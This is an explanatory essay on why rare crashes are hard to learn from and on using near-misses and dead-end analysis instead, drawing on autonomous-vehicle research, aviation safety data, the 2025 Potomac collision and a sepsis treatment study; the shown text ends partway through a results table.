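Even when a log contains some catastrophes, the ordinary records can obscure them. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) proves a theorem about how much this can slow learning.

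A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. Training changes them to raise the average of some score f over the data, such as the reward. To find out which way to change each parameter, the program estimates the *gradient*, which is how much the average score would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. It cannot check every possible situation, so it averages over n samples:

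$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i, \qquad Y_i = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(X_i)$$

Here X is a sample, such as one moment of driving, and Y is its contribution to the gradient.

Liu and Feng then divide the samples into ordinary ones and safety-critical ones, and let p be the probability that a sample is critical. They assume that the contributions of the ordinary samples average out to zero. If so, the program can replace every ordinary contribution with zero and still get the right gradient on average:

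$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \, \mathbb{I}_B(X_i)$$

The symbol 𝕀 with the subscript B equals 1 for a critical sample and 0 for an ordinary one. The two estimates have the same average but different variance, which measures how much an estimate jumps around from one batch of data to the next. To compare them, Liu and Feng make a second assumption, that the squared contributions are equally large on average in critical and ordinary samples. For a single parameter with true gradient μ, this gives

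$$\text{Var}(Y\,\mathbb{I}_B) = p\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2 \;\le\; p\left(\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2\right) = p\,\text{Var}(Y)$$

The inequality holds because p is at most 1, so subtracting pμ² takes away no more than subtracting μ². Dividing both sides by p and averaging over n samples gives the theorem:

$$\text{Var}(\tilde{\mu}) \;\ge\; 10^{r}\,\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}), \qquad r = -\log_{10} p$$

If one sample in a million is critical, r is 6, and the estimate that uses all the data has at least a million times the variance of the one that uses only critical samples.

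Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity r. Because r is a logarithm, 10 to the power r is 1/p, so events that are ten times rarer make the ratio only ten times larger. Liu and Feng (2022) wrote the ratio in the simpler 1/p form in an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

Noise from ordinary samples can hide the signal from rare critical ones. Suppose every critical sample contributes +1 to the gradient of some parameter, while each ordinary sample contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability. With one critical sample in a million, the true gradient is about 0.000001. An average over a million samples has a typical error of 0.001, a thousand times as large as the gradient, so the program's choice of which way to change the parameter is little better than chance. If the program ignores the contributions of ordinary samples, the typical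 error falls to 0.000001, about the size of the gradient. Without ignoring them, it would need a trillion samples to get the same precision.

Ignoring ordinary samples removes noise, but no formula for the gradient can add critical samples to the log. A log of a million samples contains one critical sample on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none.

### How far the theorem applies

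The assumption that ordinary samples contribute nothing on average is more reasonable for some tasks than for others. It is reasonable in Liu and Feng's example, training simulated traffic to challenge an automated car with dangerous manoeuvres, because uneventful moments teach the simulated drivers almost nothing about such manoeuvres. But a program learning to drive needs uneventful moments to learn to stay in its lane and stop at lights. The assumption suits that program only later in training, once changing its parameters would no longer improve its ordinary driving.

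When the assumption fails, the result can be worse than noise. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024), Bai, Yang and colleagues, again including Feng, trained programs to predict imminent failures in two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. The data had more than 10,000 ordinary samples for every critical one. The ordinary samples dominate the gradient and bias a program towards predicting that nothing will go wrong. Collecting more data reduces noise but not this bias, because new data arrives in the same proportions.

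Bai and colleagues got better predictions by removing the obviously safe samples, training on the harder ones that remained, and then adjusting the program using only episodes that ended in failure. Their method beat standard ones at catching failures without raising false alarms. However, they could easily collect more failures by running a simulator for longer. Driving data is also more imbalanced, often by more than a million to one according to Liu and Feng, who report that existing rebalancing methods usually cope with less than a thousand to one.

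The second assumption, about squared contributions, is most plausible at the start of training. Liu and Feng argue that the network's parameters are random then, so its errors are about as large on ordinary samples as on critical ones. As the network learns ordinary driving, contributions from ordinary samples should shrink while those from crashes stay large. If a critical sample's contribution were 100 times as large as an ordinary sample's, its square would be 10,000 times as large, and the ratio for a one-in-a-million event would fall from a million to about 100.

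The first assumption therefore fits a driving program best late in training and the second fits best early on, so the full factor of a million may never apply. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly, and a factor of 100 is still a serious handicap. The figure of a million is best read as an illustration, not a measurement of how much harder real driving systems are to train.

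Deciding which samples count as critical is difficult too. In their 2022 version, Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may not be enough, because the program also needs examples of the car avoiding a crash. This is one reason to collect near-misses.

### Rare combinations

Liu and Feng argue that rarity does the most damage when a situation has many variables. Conditions that are common separately can be very rare together. Suppose that heavy rain, darkness, a cyclist without lights and a lorry blocking the view occur independently at the junction:

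| Condition | How often | Approaches in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 1 in 5 | 200,000 |
| Heavy rain | 1 in 20 | 50,000 |
| Lorry blocking the view | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Cyclist without lights | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| All four together | 1 in 5,000,000 | 0.2 on average |

The log has thousands of examples of each condition, but there is an 82% chance that it has none with all four together. A few such cases would still be too few to estimate the risk well. By the rule of three, showing that the risk in this combination is below 1 in 100 takes 300 cases without a crash, which would mean recording about 1.5 billion approaches. And twenty conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,048,576 combinations, more than the number of approaches in the log.

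Real conditions are seldom independent. Fewer people cycle in heavy rain, which makes this combination even rarer, while darkness and drunk driving occur together more often than they would by chance. Multiplying the separate frequencies can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often conditions occur together.

A program may not need an example of every combination of conditions. If rain and darkness each double the risk, the program could guess that together they quadruple it. This guess fails when conditions interact. Drivers can easily see a cyclist without lights by day, and they can see a cyclist with lights at night. A log full of both cases could lead the program to rate an unlit cyclist at night as only slightly dangerous, even though drivers cannot see that cyclist.

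People do this kind of reasoning well. Liu and Feng point out that they typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, and few have to hit a cyclist to learn to avoid one. But a learner driver already knows, from years of walking in the dark, that unlit things are hard to see. Liu and Feng suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images could supply similar background knowledge. If so, the shortage of crash records would matter less, because the program would not have to learn everything about danger from them.

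Large fleets help as well. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's cars deal with one-in-a-million events every week. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet a once-per-million-miles event about four times a week. It would meet a once-per-100-million-miles event about twice a year, probably in different weather and traffic each time. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot find every unusual case on the road and uses simulation to look for more.

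### Why safer systems have less to learn from

As a system improves, it has fewer failures to learn from. Suppose engineers need to study 100 crashes to find enough faults to halve a fleet's crash rate. If the fleet starts with one crash per million miles, the first halving takes 100 million miles, the second 200 million and the third 400 million. Seven halvings would reduce the rate to one crash per 128 million miles and take 12.7 billion miles in total. Real engineers may learn more from some crashes than from others, but as long as they depend on crashes, each improvement makes the next one slower.

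Kalra and Paddock noticed the same effect in testing, where a safer car's failure rate is harder to measure precisely. Showing that a very safe car is safer than human drivers does not get harder. Waymo had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would be expected to have 58, which leaves little doubt that its cars are safer on the roads they use. But 3 crashes are too few to show how safe the cars are. Allowing for chance, the long-run average number of serious crashes over the same distance could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, a fourteenfold range. If a software update halved the risk, Waymo could drive hundreds of millions more miles before the difference was clear from its count of serious crashes.

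Human drivers, by contrast, still have plenty of serious crashes. TRIP counts 36,640 deaths on US roads in 2025 alone.

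## Near-misses as evidence about accidents that have not happened

The 100 drivers who swerved onto the shoulder at the junction probably left no crash in the log, so a count of crashes cannot show that swerving was the most dangerous thing anyone tried. But several of them may have come very close to hitting something. Suppose the log also records how close each driver came, and that a near-miss is any approach that got within 1.5 seconds of a collision without ending in one:

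| What the driver does | Approaches | Near-misses | Near-miss rate | True risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes early | 990,000 | 990 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Keeps speed | 9,900 | 198 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Swerves onto the shoulder | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.5% |

The near-miss rates rank the three actions correctly by risk, even if no swerve ended in a crash. They don't give the risks themselves, because the ratio of crashes to near-misses differs between actions. In this example there is one crash for every 20 near-misses after swerving or keeping speed, but one for every 100 after braking early. A log with no crashes from swerving doesn't show this ratio for swerving.

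### Measures and thresholds

The usual measure on the road is *time to collision*, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For one car behind another, it is the gap d divided by the closing speed v. A related measure is the braking needed to avoid the collision:

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{d}{v}, \qquad \text{braking needed} = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

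Time to collision and required braking can rank the same events differently. A car that is 5 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has 1 second left before a collision, but can avoid it by braking gently, at 2.5 m/s². A car that is 32 metres behind and closing at 20 metres per second has 1.6 seconds left, but must brake at 6.25 m/s², close to an emergency stop. If near-misses are defined as events with less than 1.5 seconds left, only the first case is included.

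*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses both measures to sort the failures of a simulated automated truck. It counts a time to collision below 1.5 seconds as a near-miss, and it calls a failure unavoidable if the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s², which it cannot do. A method that searches for failures produced nine collisions and ten near-misses in 300 runs. Four of the collisions were unavoidable. The other five were the fault of the truck's planner, the software that chooses its path, so engineers can learn the most from them.

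The 1.5-second threshold is arbitrary. Li and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on a threshold, that values between 1 and 2.5 seconds are ambiguous, and that countless events below 1.5 seconds end safely. Any count of near-misses therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen.

Other definitions depend on what people did or noticed. The SHRP 2 team and Zhai and colleagues looked for evasive action, so their definitions leave out a driver who runs a red light while reading a text message and happens to meet nobody. Aviation uses voluntary reports as well as the distance between aircraft, and a rise in reports can mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more conscientious about reporting.

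### The argument for using them

The case for learning from near-misses has two premises. The first is that near-misses are far more common than accidents, so many can be logged quickly without anyone being hurt. The second is that they have the same causes as accidents. If both are true, a program that learns to avoid near-misses should also avoid accidents.

Near-misses are usually more common than accidents, but the ratio depends on how each is defined. In the SHRP 2 driving study, near-misses outnumbered crashes by less than two to one because the study defined crashes so broadly. The ratio of near-misses to fatal crashes would be far higher.

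The premise about shared causes is harder to establish, and the conclusion depends on it. By definition,

$$\text{accident rate} = \text{near-miss rate} \times \text{accidents per near-miss}$$

Halving the near-miss rate halves the accident rate only if the number of accidents per near-miss stays the same. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near-misses a year. In 990 of them, a driver changes lanes too tightly, and there is one crash for every 100,000 such near-misses. In the other 10, a driver has fallen asleep, and there is one crash for every 10 such near-misses. A campaign that halved the tight lane changes would cut near-misses by almost 50% but crashes by only about 0.5%, because nearly all the crashes come from sleeping drivers.

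### Heinrich's triangle and its critics

The idea that minor and serious accidents share causes owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle, with the harmless accidents at the base, and many concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing the number of those accidents. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near-misses for every serious injury.

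Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, criticized Heinrich's triangle in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). He pointed out that nobody can check the original ratio, because Heinrich's records have not survived. He also cited insurance figures in which small claims had fallen much faster than large ones, which would not happen if the ratio were fixed.

Even if the records were found, a ratio would be weak evidence of shared causes. A warehouse might have 300 paper cuts for every worker killed by a forklift truck, but preventing the paper cuts would not prevent the deaths. Heinrich was more careful than the triangle suggests. He was describing 330 accidents of the same kind, which makes the claim much more believable. For example, a worker who slips on an icy ladder can be bruised or killed depending on how high he was, and clearing the ice prevents both injuries and deaths.

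### When minor incidents and deaths move apart

Airlines keep good records of both deaths and less serious events, so we can use their data to test whether one predicts the other. Barnett (1997) calculated how several counts of non-fatal events correlated with passenger death risk across the major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. In aviation, an "incident" is an event that affected safety but was not serious enough to count as an accident. If non-fatal events predict deaths, the correlations should be positive.

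| Events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

The correlations between an airline's incidents or accidents and its passengers' risk of death are all negative. Chance is a better explanation for this than careful airlines reporting more. There were only about ten major US airlines, and with ten data points a correlation needs to be larger than about 0.63, in either direction, before it can be distinguished from chance. Reporting should also matter least for serious accidents, which are hard to hide, yet those have the most negative correlation. So the figures give no reason to think that having more incidents makes an airline safer, but they do mean that ranking these airlines by their incidents would not have helped anyone predict which was most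 likely to kill a passenger.

Changes over time also give little reason to treat incidents as a guide to fatal accidents. Barnett notes that the rate of accidents and incidents on US domestic flights doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the death risk per flight fell by a factor of three. Better reporting could explain some of the rise, but not the fall in death risk.

Barnett and Wang (2000) measured deaths directly in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*. They calculated that somebody who took a random US domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years before dying in a crash. This measure is clear, but at one death in roughly 7 million flights, judging a new airline by it is as slow as judging a new fleet of cars by road deaths.

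Construction gives a more extreme result. In *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998), Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found a correlation of −0.82 between fatal and non-fatal accidents in the Finnish building industry. Minor injuries are unlikely to protect builders from death, so something else probably pushed the two in opposite directions, such as changes in the kind of work or in how readily people reported small injuries.

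These studies all lump different kinds of event together. They are evidence against using the total number of incidents as a safety score, and against rewarding a program for lowering it. They provide much less evidence about whether a particular near-miss resembles a particular accident. The near-miss outside Dulles in 1974 had the same cause as the crash that followed it.

### Extrapolating from near-misses to crashes

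If the near-misses in a log come from the same process as crashes, *extreme value theory* can estimate the chance of a crash even when the log contains none. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

Let X be the time to collision with its sign reversed, so that larger values are more dangerous and a collision happens at X = 0. A near-miss is any value above the threshold u = −1.5. For a wide range of processes, and a high enough threshold, the values beyond the threshold approximately follow a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution:

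$$P(X > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \xi \, \frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ sets how far values typically spread beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how quickly more extreme values become less likely. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at σ/|ξ| beyond the threshold, and nothing worse can happen.

A collision lies 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold. If the analyst estimates a scale of 0.35 and a shape of −0.2, the chance that an event which has crossed the threshold goes all the way to a crash is

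$$\left(1 - 0.2 \times \frac{1.5}{0.35}\right)^{5} \approx 0.143^5 \approx 0.00006$$

This is about 1 in 17,000. Multiplying it by the number of such events per year gives an expected number of crashes per year. But the answer changes wildly with the shape:

| Shape ξ | Of 1,000 events below 1.5 s, number below 1 s | Number below 0.5 s | Chance of a crash per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 171 | 7 | 0 |
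| −0.2 | 186 | 14 | 0.00006 |
| −0.1 | 214 | 35 | 0.004 |

With a shape of −0.25, the curve stops 1.4 seconds beyond the threshold, a tenth of a second short of a collision, so the formula gives a crash zero probability. With −0.1, a crash is more than 60 times as likely as with −0.2. The three curves are fairly similar between 1.5 seconds and 1 second, where most of the data lie, and separate only near zero, where a log has few events or none.

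Collecting more near-misses reduces the uncertainty slowly. If the true shape parameter is −0.2, the standard large-sample approximation implies that 1,000 near-misses would leave the crash probability uncertain by a factor of about 30 in each direction. With 10,000, the factor is still about three. Both figures assume that the curve is correct all the way down to zero. Li and colleagues object that the method makes strong assumptions about the shape of the tail that are hard to verify.

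The way crashes happen gives reason to doubt those assumptions. Most drivers who get within 1.5 seconds of a collision see it coming and brake, but some of the drivers who crash never looked up. If crashes come mostly from people who did not react, a curve fitted to people who reacted just in time describes the wrong population and will probably underestimate the risk.

Researchers are working on the cruder simplifications. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) applied extreme value models to sensor data from Waymo's cars. They used a two-dimensional version of time to collision, which isn't limited to one car following another. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) criticize existing models for oversimplifying collision geometry, neglecting how vehicles interact with the road and its surroundings,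 and not properly accounting for differences between places. A better model of geometry makes the measure more meaningful, but it can't supply the missing observations near zero.

It also matters which near-misses are logged. Zhai and colleagues fitted a related extreme value curve to their videos from social media. The curve describes the danger in videos that people choose to upload, and there is no simple way to estimate the danger on the road from it.

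### The case for learning from what did not happen

Li and colleagues know these objections and raise several of them themselves, but still argue that crash prediction has to draw on near-misses. They compare the problem to a field with a billion identical-looking keys and one landmine, which explodes only when somebody tries the one key that fits it. After thousands of harmless tries the field looks safe, even though nobody has tried the key that fits.

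Their mathematical argument concerns how much a log can reveal about a crash rate. The relative error in an estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of crashes. Ten crashes therefore leave an error of about 32%, however many million uneventful approaches surround them. Li and colleagues propose adding near-misses in which a model puts the chance of a crash above some threshold. If near-miss i had a chance p_i of becoming a crash, the log as a whole implies

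$$\text{expected crashes} = \sum_i p_i$$

A thousand near-misses that each had a 1% chance of becoming a crash add as much to this sum as ten crashes, and the sum varies far less from year to year than a count of ten crashes.

Each p_i is estimated by a model. If the model doubles every probability, the total will also be twice its true value, and a larger log will reduce the random error but not this bias. To get better estimates, Li and colleagues want to rerun recorded events in a simulator under slightly different circumstances, such as the driver braking half a second later. If 30 of 100 altered versions ended in a collision, the near-miss would count as 0.3 of a crash. This improves on an arbitrary threshold because it examines what causes a crash, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

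Li and colleagues consider measures such as time to collision reliable for ranking events by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. A ranking is often enough for a learning program, which has to choose the better of two actions. If the model doubles every p_i, it does so for both actions, and the choice stays the same. The choice goes wrong when the error differs between actions, as it would if one action led mostly to tight but harmless passes and the other to drivers who never looked up.

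### Training on near-misses

The most direct evidence that near-misses help a machine learn comes from a University of Michigan project published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Henry Liu, who co-wrote the work on the curse of rarity and directs the university's Mcity test track, was part of the project. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, the researchers wanted to overcome what Liu calls the seesaw problem. Engineers find a fault in a driving program and train it on simulated variations of that fault, and later another side of the same fault or a completely new one appears.

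The usual response is to add many crashes to the training data. The Michigan team combined crashes with near-misses, which were about a thousand times as common as crashes in the team's simulations. Liu says this works because a near-miss shows the vehicle getting through a dangerous situation safely, so the program learns what to do as well as what to avoid.

At Mcity, the approach improved the vehicle's safety performance by 90%, or "up to 90%" according to a caption in the university's announcement. The announcement contrasts the approach with training that concentrates on crashes, but doesn't specify whether the baseline for the 90% was such training or the vehicle's earlier software. It also doesn't define safety performance. The figure therefore doesn't show that the approach would reduce crashes on public roads by 90%.

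The training events were also simulated. *Self-driving cars*, from the university's transport research institute (UMTRI), describes a framework that generates valuable situations in simulation and prioritizes them in training. The project is therefore good evidence that near-misses are worth including in training when a team can produce as many as it likes and see exactly how close each one came to an accident. A log of human near-misses has neither advantage, and the people in it may have escaped by doing things a machine would not do.

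In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain more fully why it matters that the car can escape. Many simulated tests train other cars to hit the automated one, but a car that four others attack from different sides at once has practically no way to escape. Because no steering or braking could have helped, the car learns nothing about which to choose. Yang and colleagues borrow an idea from educational psychology, that learners gain most from tasks slightly beyond what they can already do alone.

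The experiments apply this idea to a simulated stretch of straight motorway. The surrounding cars earned reward for getting close to the automated car and obstructing it, and lost reward for hitting it hard. Training alternated between these attackers and the automated car, with one side's policy fixed while the other learned. As the automated car got better at escaping, the attacks could get harder. Collisions during training stayed mild, and the attackers spent more time obstructing the car than ordinary simulated traffic did. The tests are small, with three attacking cars in the main comparison, and they are stronger evidence that the method produces near-misses than that the resulting driver is safe. Still, they suggest that the most useful near-misses in a human log are likely to be those in which a different action would have changed the outcome.

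### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board were killed. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents.

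There was already evidence of the danger. According to NTSB figures reported by Michigan Public (2025), the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights between October 2021 and December 2024, counting take-offs and landings separately. Over the same period, there were 15,214 "close-proximity events", or about 13 a day, in which an airliner and a helicopter were within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

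In this case, the near-misses and the accident did share causes. The NTSB's March 2025 analysis also found that at least once a month from 2011 to 2024, a helicopter near the airport set off a cockpit alarm that warns airline pilots of an imminent collision. In more than half of those cases the helicopter may have been above its altitude limit, and about two-thirds of them happened at night. According to FlightGlobal, the Black Hawk was flying at night, at about 300 feet on a route with a 200-foot limit. Even a helicopter within the limit could pass only about 75 feet below an aircraft descending to the runway the jet was approaching.

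The NTSB said the probable cause was the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and its failure to regularly review its routes and the available data and to act on earlier recommendations. The NTSB also blamed reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters on the day of the preliminary report that "there clearly were indicators, where safety trending could occur."

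It is less clear what an analyst could have learned from the counts alone at the end of 2024. No collision had followed any of the 85 closest encounters, so by the rule of three the chance of a collision in each could have been as high as 3.5%. At one encounter every two weeks, that would mean a collision as often as about every 13 months. Using all 15,214 events lowers the bound to about 1 in 5,000 per event, but these events were so much more frequent that the result is the same 13 months. Both results depend only on the 39 months that had passed without a collision. Counting near-misses does not tighten the bound on the accident rate unless the analyst knows something about how near-misses turn into accidents.

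Hindsight also makes the figures look more damning. To judge whether 15,214 was a high number, an analyst would have needed the same count for other airports with busy helicopter routes, including those that never had a collision. This is the problem of missing exposure again. But the analyst could have seen that something was wrong without a forecast. The near-misses were most useful as a reason to look at the map, which showed a helicopter route crossing beneath a runway approach with a gap of 75 feet. The alarms showed helicopters exceeding the maximum altitude meant to preserve that gap.

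### A warning or a success

Every one of those encounters ended safely, which could also mean that the pilots and controllers were coping. Both readings are reasonable, because a near-miss is evidence that danger arises more often than people thought, and its safe ending is evidence that danger leads to an accident less often. But people give the safe ending too much weight. Eighty-five such encounters are enough to show that close encounters are routine, but they don't rule out that one in 29 will kill somebody.

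In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people interpret near-misses. In one experiment, students and people from NASA and its contractors judged a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. People judged the lucky manager much like the successful one and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

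In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a dust storm might wreck its wheels. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were much more willing to drive on than those who did not, although the experimenters had told both groups the chance of failure. It would have been reasonable to take some comfort from the earlier storms if that chance had been unknown, but the participants knew it, and the escapes made the same risk feel smaller.

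Whether a near-miss makes people more or less cautious depends on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), tested decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. When people saw an earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, they took fewer precautions. When the description emphasized how close the event had come to disaster, they took more. These decisions were hypothetical, but NASA's managers had behaved in a similar way before the Challenger launch. The safe return of each flight with damaged O-rings had helped persuade them that the joints could tolerate the damage.

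A learning program can make the same mistake for a simpler reason. If its reward penalizes crashes but not near-misses, a near-miss counts as a success. A driver who overtook on a blind bend without crashing arrived sooner, so the program learns to favor overtaking there, and ten thousand near-misses like this would make it more likely to take such risks.

Designers can avoid this by penalising closeness itself, as Guillen-Perez did by penalising a short time to the vehicle ahead. A near-miss then counts as a warning, but somebody has to choose the threshold and the size of the penalty, and a crude penalty can fall on the wrong action. Suppose a driver goes too fast past a row of parked cars, a child runs out, and the driver swerves and misses the child by half a second. The car is closest to the child during the swerve, so a crude penalty would fall on the best thing the driver did instead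 of on the speeding several seconds earlier, when nothing was close.

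## Learning which states and actions to avoid from recorded failures

A penalty for crashes can fall on the wrong action too. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on an icy road between crash barriers, and stationary traffic blocks the road 150 metres ahead. The car can slow down by only 1 m/s² on the ice, so it needs 200 metres to stop. The driver brakes at once and hits the traffic ten seconds later, at 10 metres per second. At ten entries a second, the log holds 100 examples of braking followed by a crash. A program that penalised whatever the driver was doing before the crash would learn that braking causes crashes.

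### Outcomes, dangerous actions and dead-ends

The log records the crash, so the bad outcome is easy to find. The dangerous action came earlier, when the driver entered the last 200 metres without slowing down. From then until the impact, the car was in a *dead-end*, a state from which the bad outcome follows whatever anyone does next. The log does not mark where the dead-end began.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) illustrates the problem with a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is a disaster. Banning the final action would not prevent the disaster, because it became unavoidable when the program entered the chain. Finding the action to ban is harder still when that action leads to disaster only some of the time.

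Shperberg and colleagues' system keeps a list of catastrophic pairs of states and actions, and blocks each action in the state it is paired with. A fleet can share the list, so that no machine repeats another's mistake. In a simple simulated world, programs with the list took fewer catastrophic actions than programs that used the same learning method without it. But somebody has to work out which action was at fault, and they assumed that the program receives this information. They suggest that experts could supply it, as investigators already do after aircraft accidents, but most road crashes get no such investigation.

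The list also depends on exact matches, but a real car is almost never in the same position at the same speed twice. A program can block similar states too, but it can then block safe actions or still miss dangerous ones.

### What thin data can show

Identifying a dangerous treatment requires records of enough similar patients who received it and did badly, whereas identifying the best treatment requires the same kind of evidence about every alternative and every treatment that might follow. If doctors choose among 25 treatments every four hours, they make 18 choices in three days, and there are more than 10²⁵ possible sequences. No hospital will ever record more than a tiny fraction of them.

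Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) formalize this argument in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. A dead-end leads only to other dead-ends or to death, so a program can score dead-ends without working out what would happen in other states, where the number of possible courses of treatment grows exponentially with their length. The researchers conclude that, under certain assumptions, learning what to avoid is an exponentially smaller problem than learning what is best.

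Under one of those assumptions, the program treats every action as fatal until the records show otherwise. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that this extreme pessimism makes every untried action seem to lead to a dead-end. The claim that a state is a dead-end also covers treatments that nobody gave, so no number of deaths can prove it, though a single recovery from that state can disprove it.

A doctor who knows what to avoid may also still have no good option. If 24 of the 25 treatments have terrible records, the last one is not necessarily better. And a treatment after which 90 of 100 patients died might still have been the best available, if 95 would have died with any other. Learning what to avoid therefore helps most when the log contains both a dangerous action and a safer one in similar states.

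### Two copies of the decision problem

Fatemi and colleagues built on this idea with dead-end discovery, a method that works backwards from outcomes to the actions that made them unavoidable. It makes two copies of the decision problem, with the same patients and treatments but different rewards. In the first, the reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step. In the second, it is +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither copy discounts later rewards.

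Each treatment then gets a value, written Q. This is the total reward to expect if doctors give the treatment now and make the best possible choices afterwards. In the first copy it satisfies

$$Q_D(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[\, r_D(s,a,s') + \max_{a'} Q_D(s',a') \right]$$

where s′ is the next state, r_D is the reward on reaching it, and a′ is the next treatment. A patient can die only once, so the total reward is −1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who recovers. The value is therefore minus the lowest achievable probability of death. It has three parts:

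$$\text{lowest achievable risk of death} = P_D + F_D + M_D$$

P_D is the chance that the treatment leads to a dead-end, and F_D is the chance that the patient dies immediately. M_D is the chance that the patient reaches a state where recovery is still possible but later dies despite the best care.

Suppose a treatment leads to a dead-end with probability 0.3 and to immediate death with probability 0.1. Otherwise, the patient reaches a state in which the best care still loses 20% of patients:

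| Where the treatment leads | Probability | Lowest risk of death from there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dead-end | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Immediate death | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A state with some hope | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.52 |

The value is −0.52. Fatemi and colleagues then limit how often a policy π may choose the treatment:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a) = 1 - 0.52 = 0.48$$

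The policy may therefore choose this treatment at most 48% of the time. This limit comes from a simpler requirement that if a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability λ or more, the policy should choose it with probability 1 − λ or less. For this treatment, the probability of either outcome is 0.4, so the requirement alone would allow 60%. The value-based limit is stricter because it also counts deaths that the best later care cannot prevent. It is also easier to apply because it doesn't require a list of dead-ends.

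On the icy road, the values of the actions differ only where the choice between them could still have prevented the crash. Within the last 200 metres, every action has a value of −1, so there is no reason in the log to prefer one to another. Just before that point, braking has a value near 0 and keeping speed has a value of −1.

However, the rule is a weak guide to action. If another treatment were certain to save the patient, a policy could still choose the dangerous one 48% of the time, and 25% of patients would die unnecessarily (0.48 × 0.52). The rule can also be impossible to follow. If a doctor has only two treatments and each has a value of −0.52, the limits add up to only 96%, but the choices must total 100%. In a dead-end, every limit is zero. Fatemi and colleagues intend the method to narrow a doctor's options, and this use avoids both problems.

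Scoring death or a crash as all or nothing also leaves out differences in severity. The driver on the ice halved the impact speed by braking, but a program that used only these values would rate braking no better than not braking.

The second copy works the same way, and its value is the highest achievable probability of recovery, which is 0.48 in the example. If every patient eventually dies or recovers, this value is always one minus the lowest risk of death, so it adds no information. Estimating both values still helps in practice because the program uses separate neural networks, which make different errors, and raises a warning only when both indicate danger.

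### The sepsis study

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died. The records came from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston hospital database. The program used 44 measurements to summarise each patient's condition every four hours. Each of the 25 possible treatments combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

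Final moments before death are rare in such data, so the researchers added two of them to every 62 randomly chosen steps during training. They tested the program on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, none of whom were in the training data. A treatment got a red flag if the networks estimated its lowest achievable risk of death at 25% or more and its best chance of recovery at 75% or less.

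| Time before the end of the record | Treatments flagged in patients who died | Treatments flagged in survivors |
|---|---|---|
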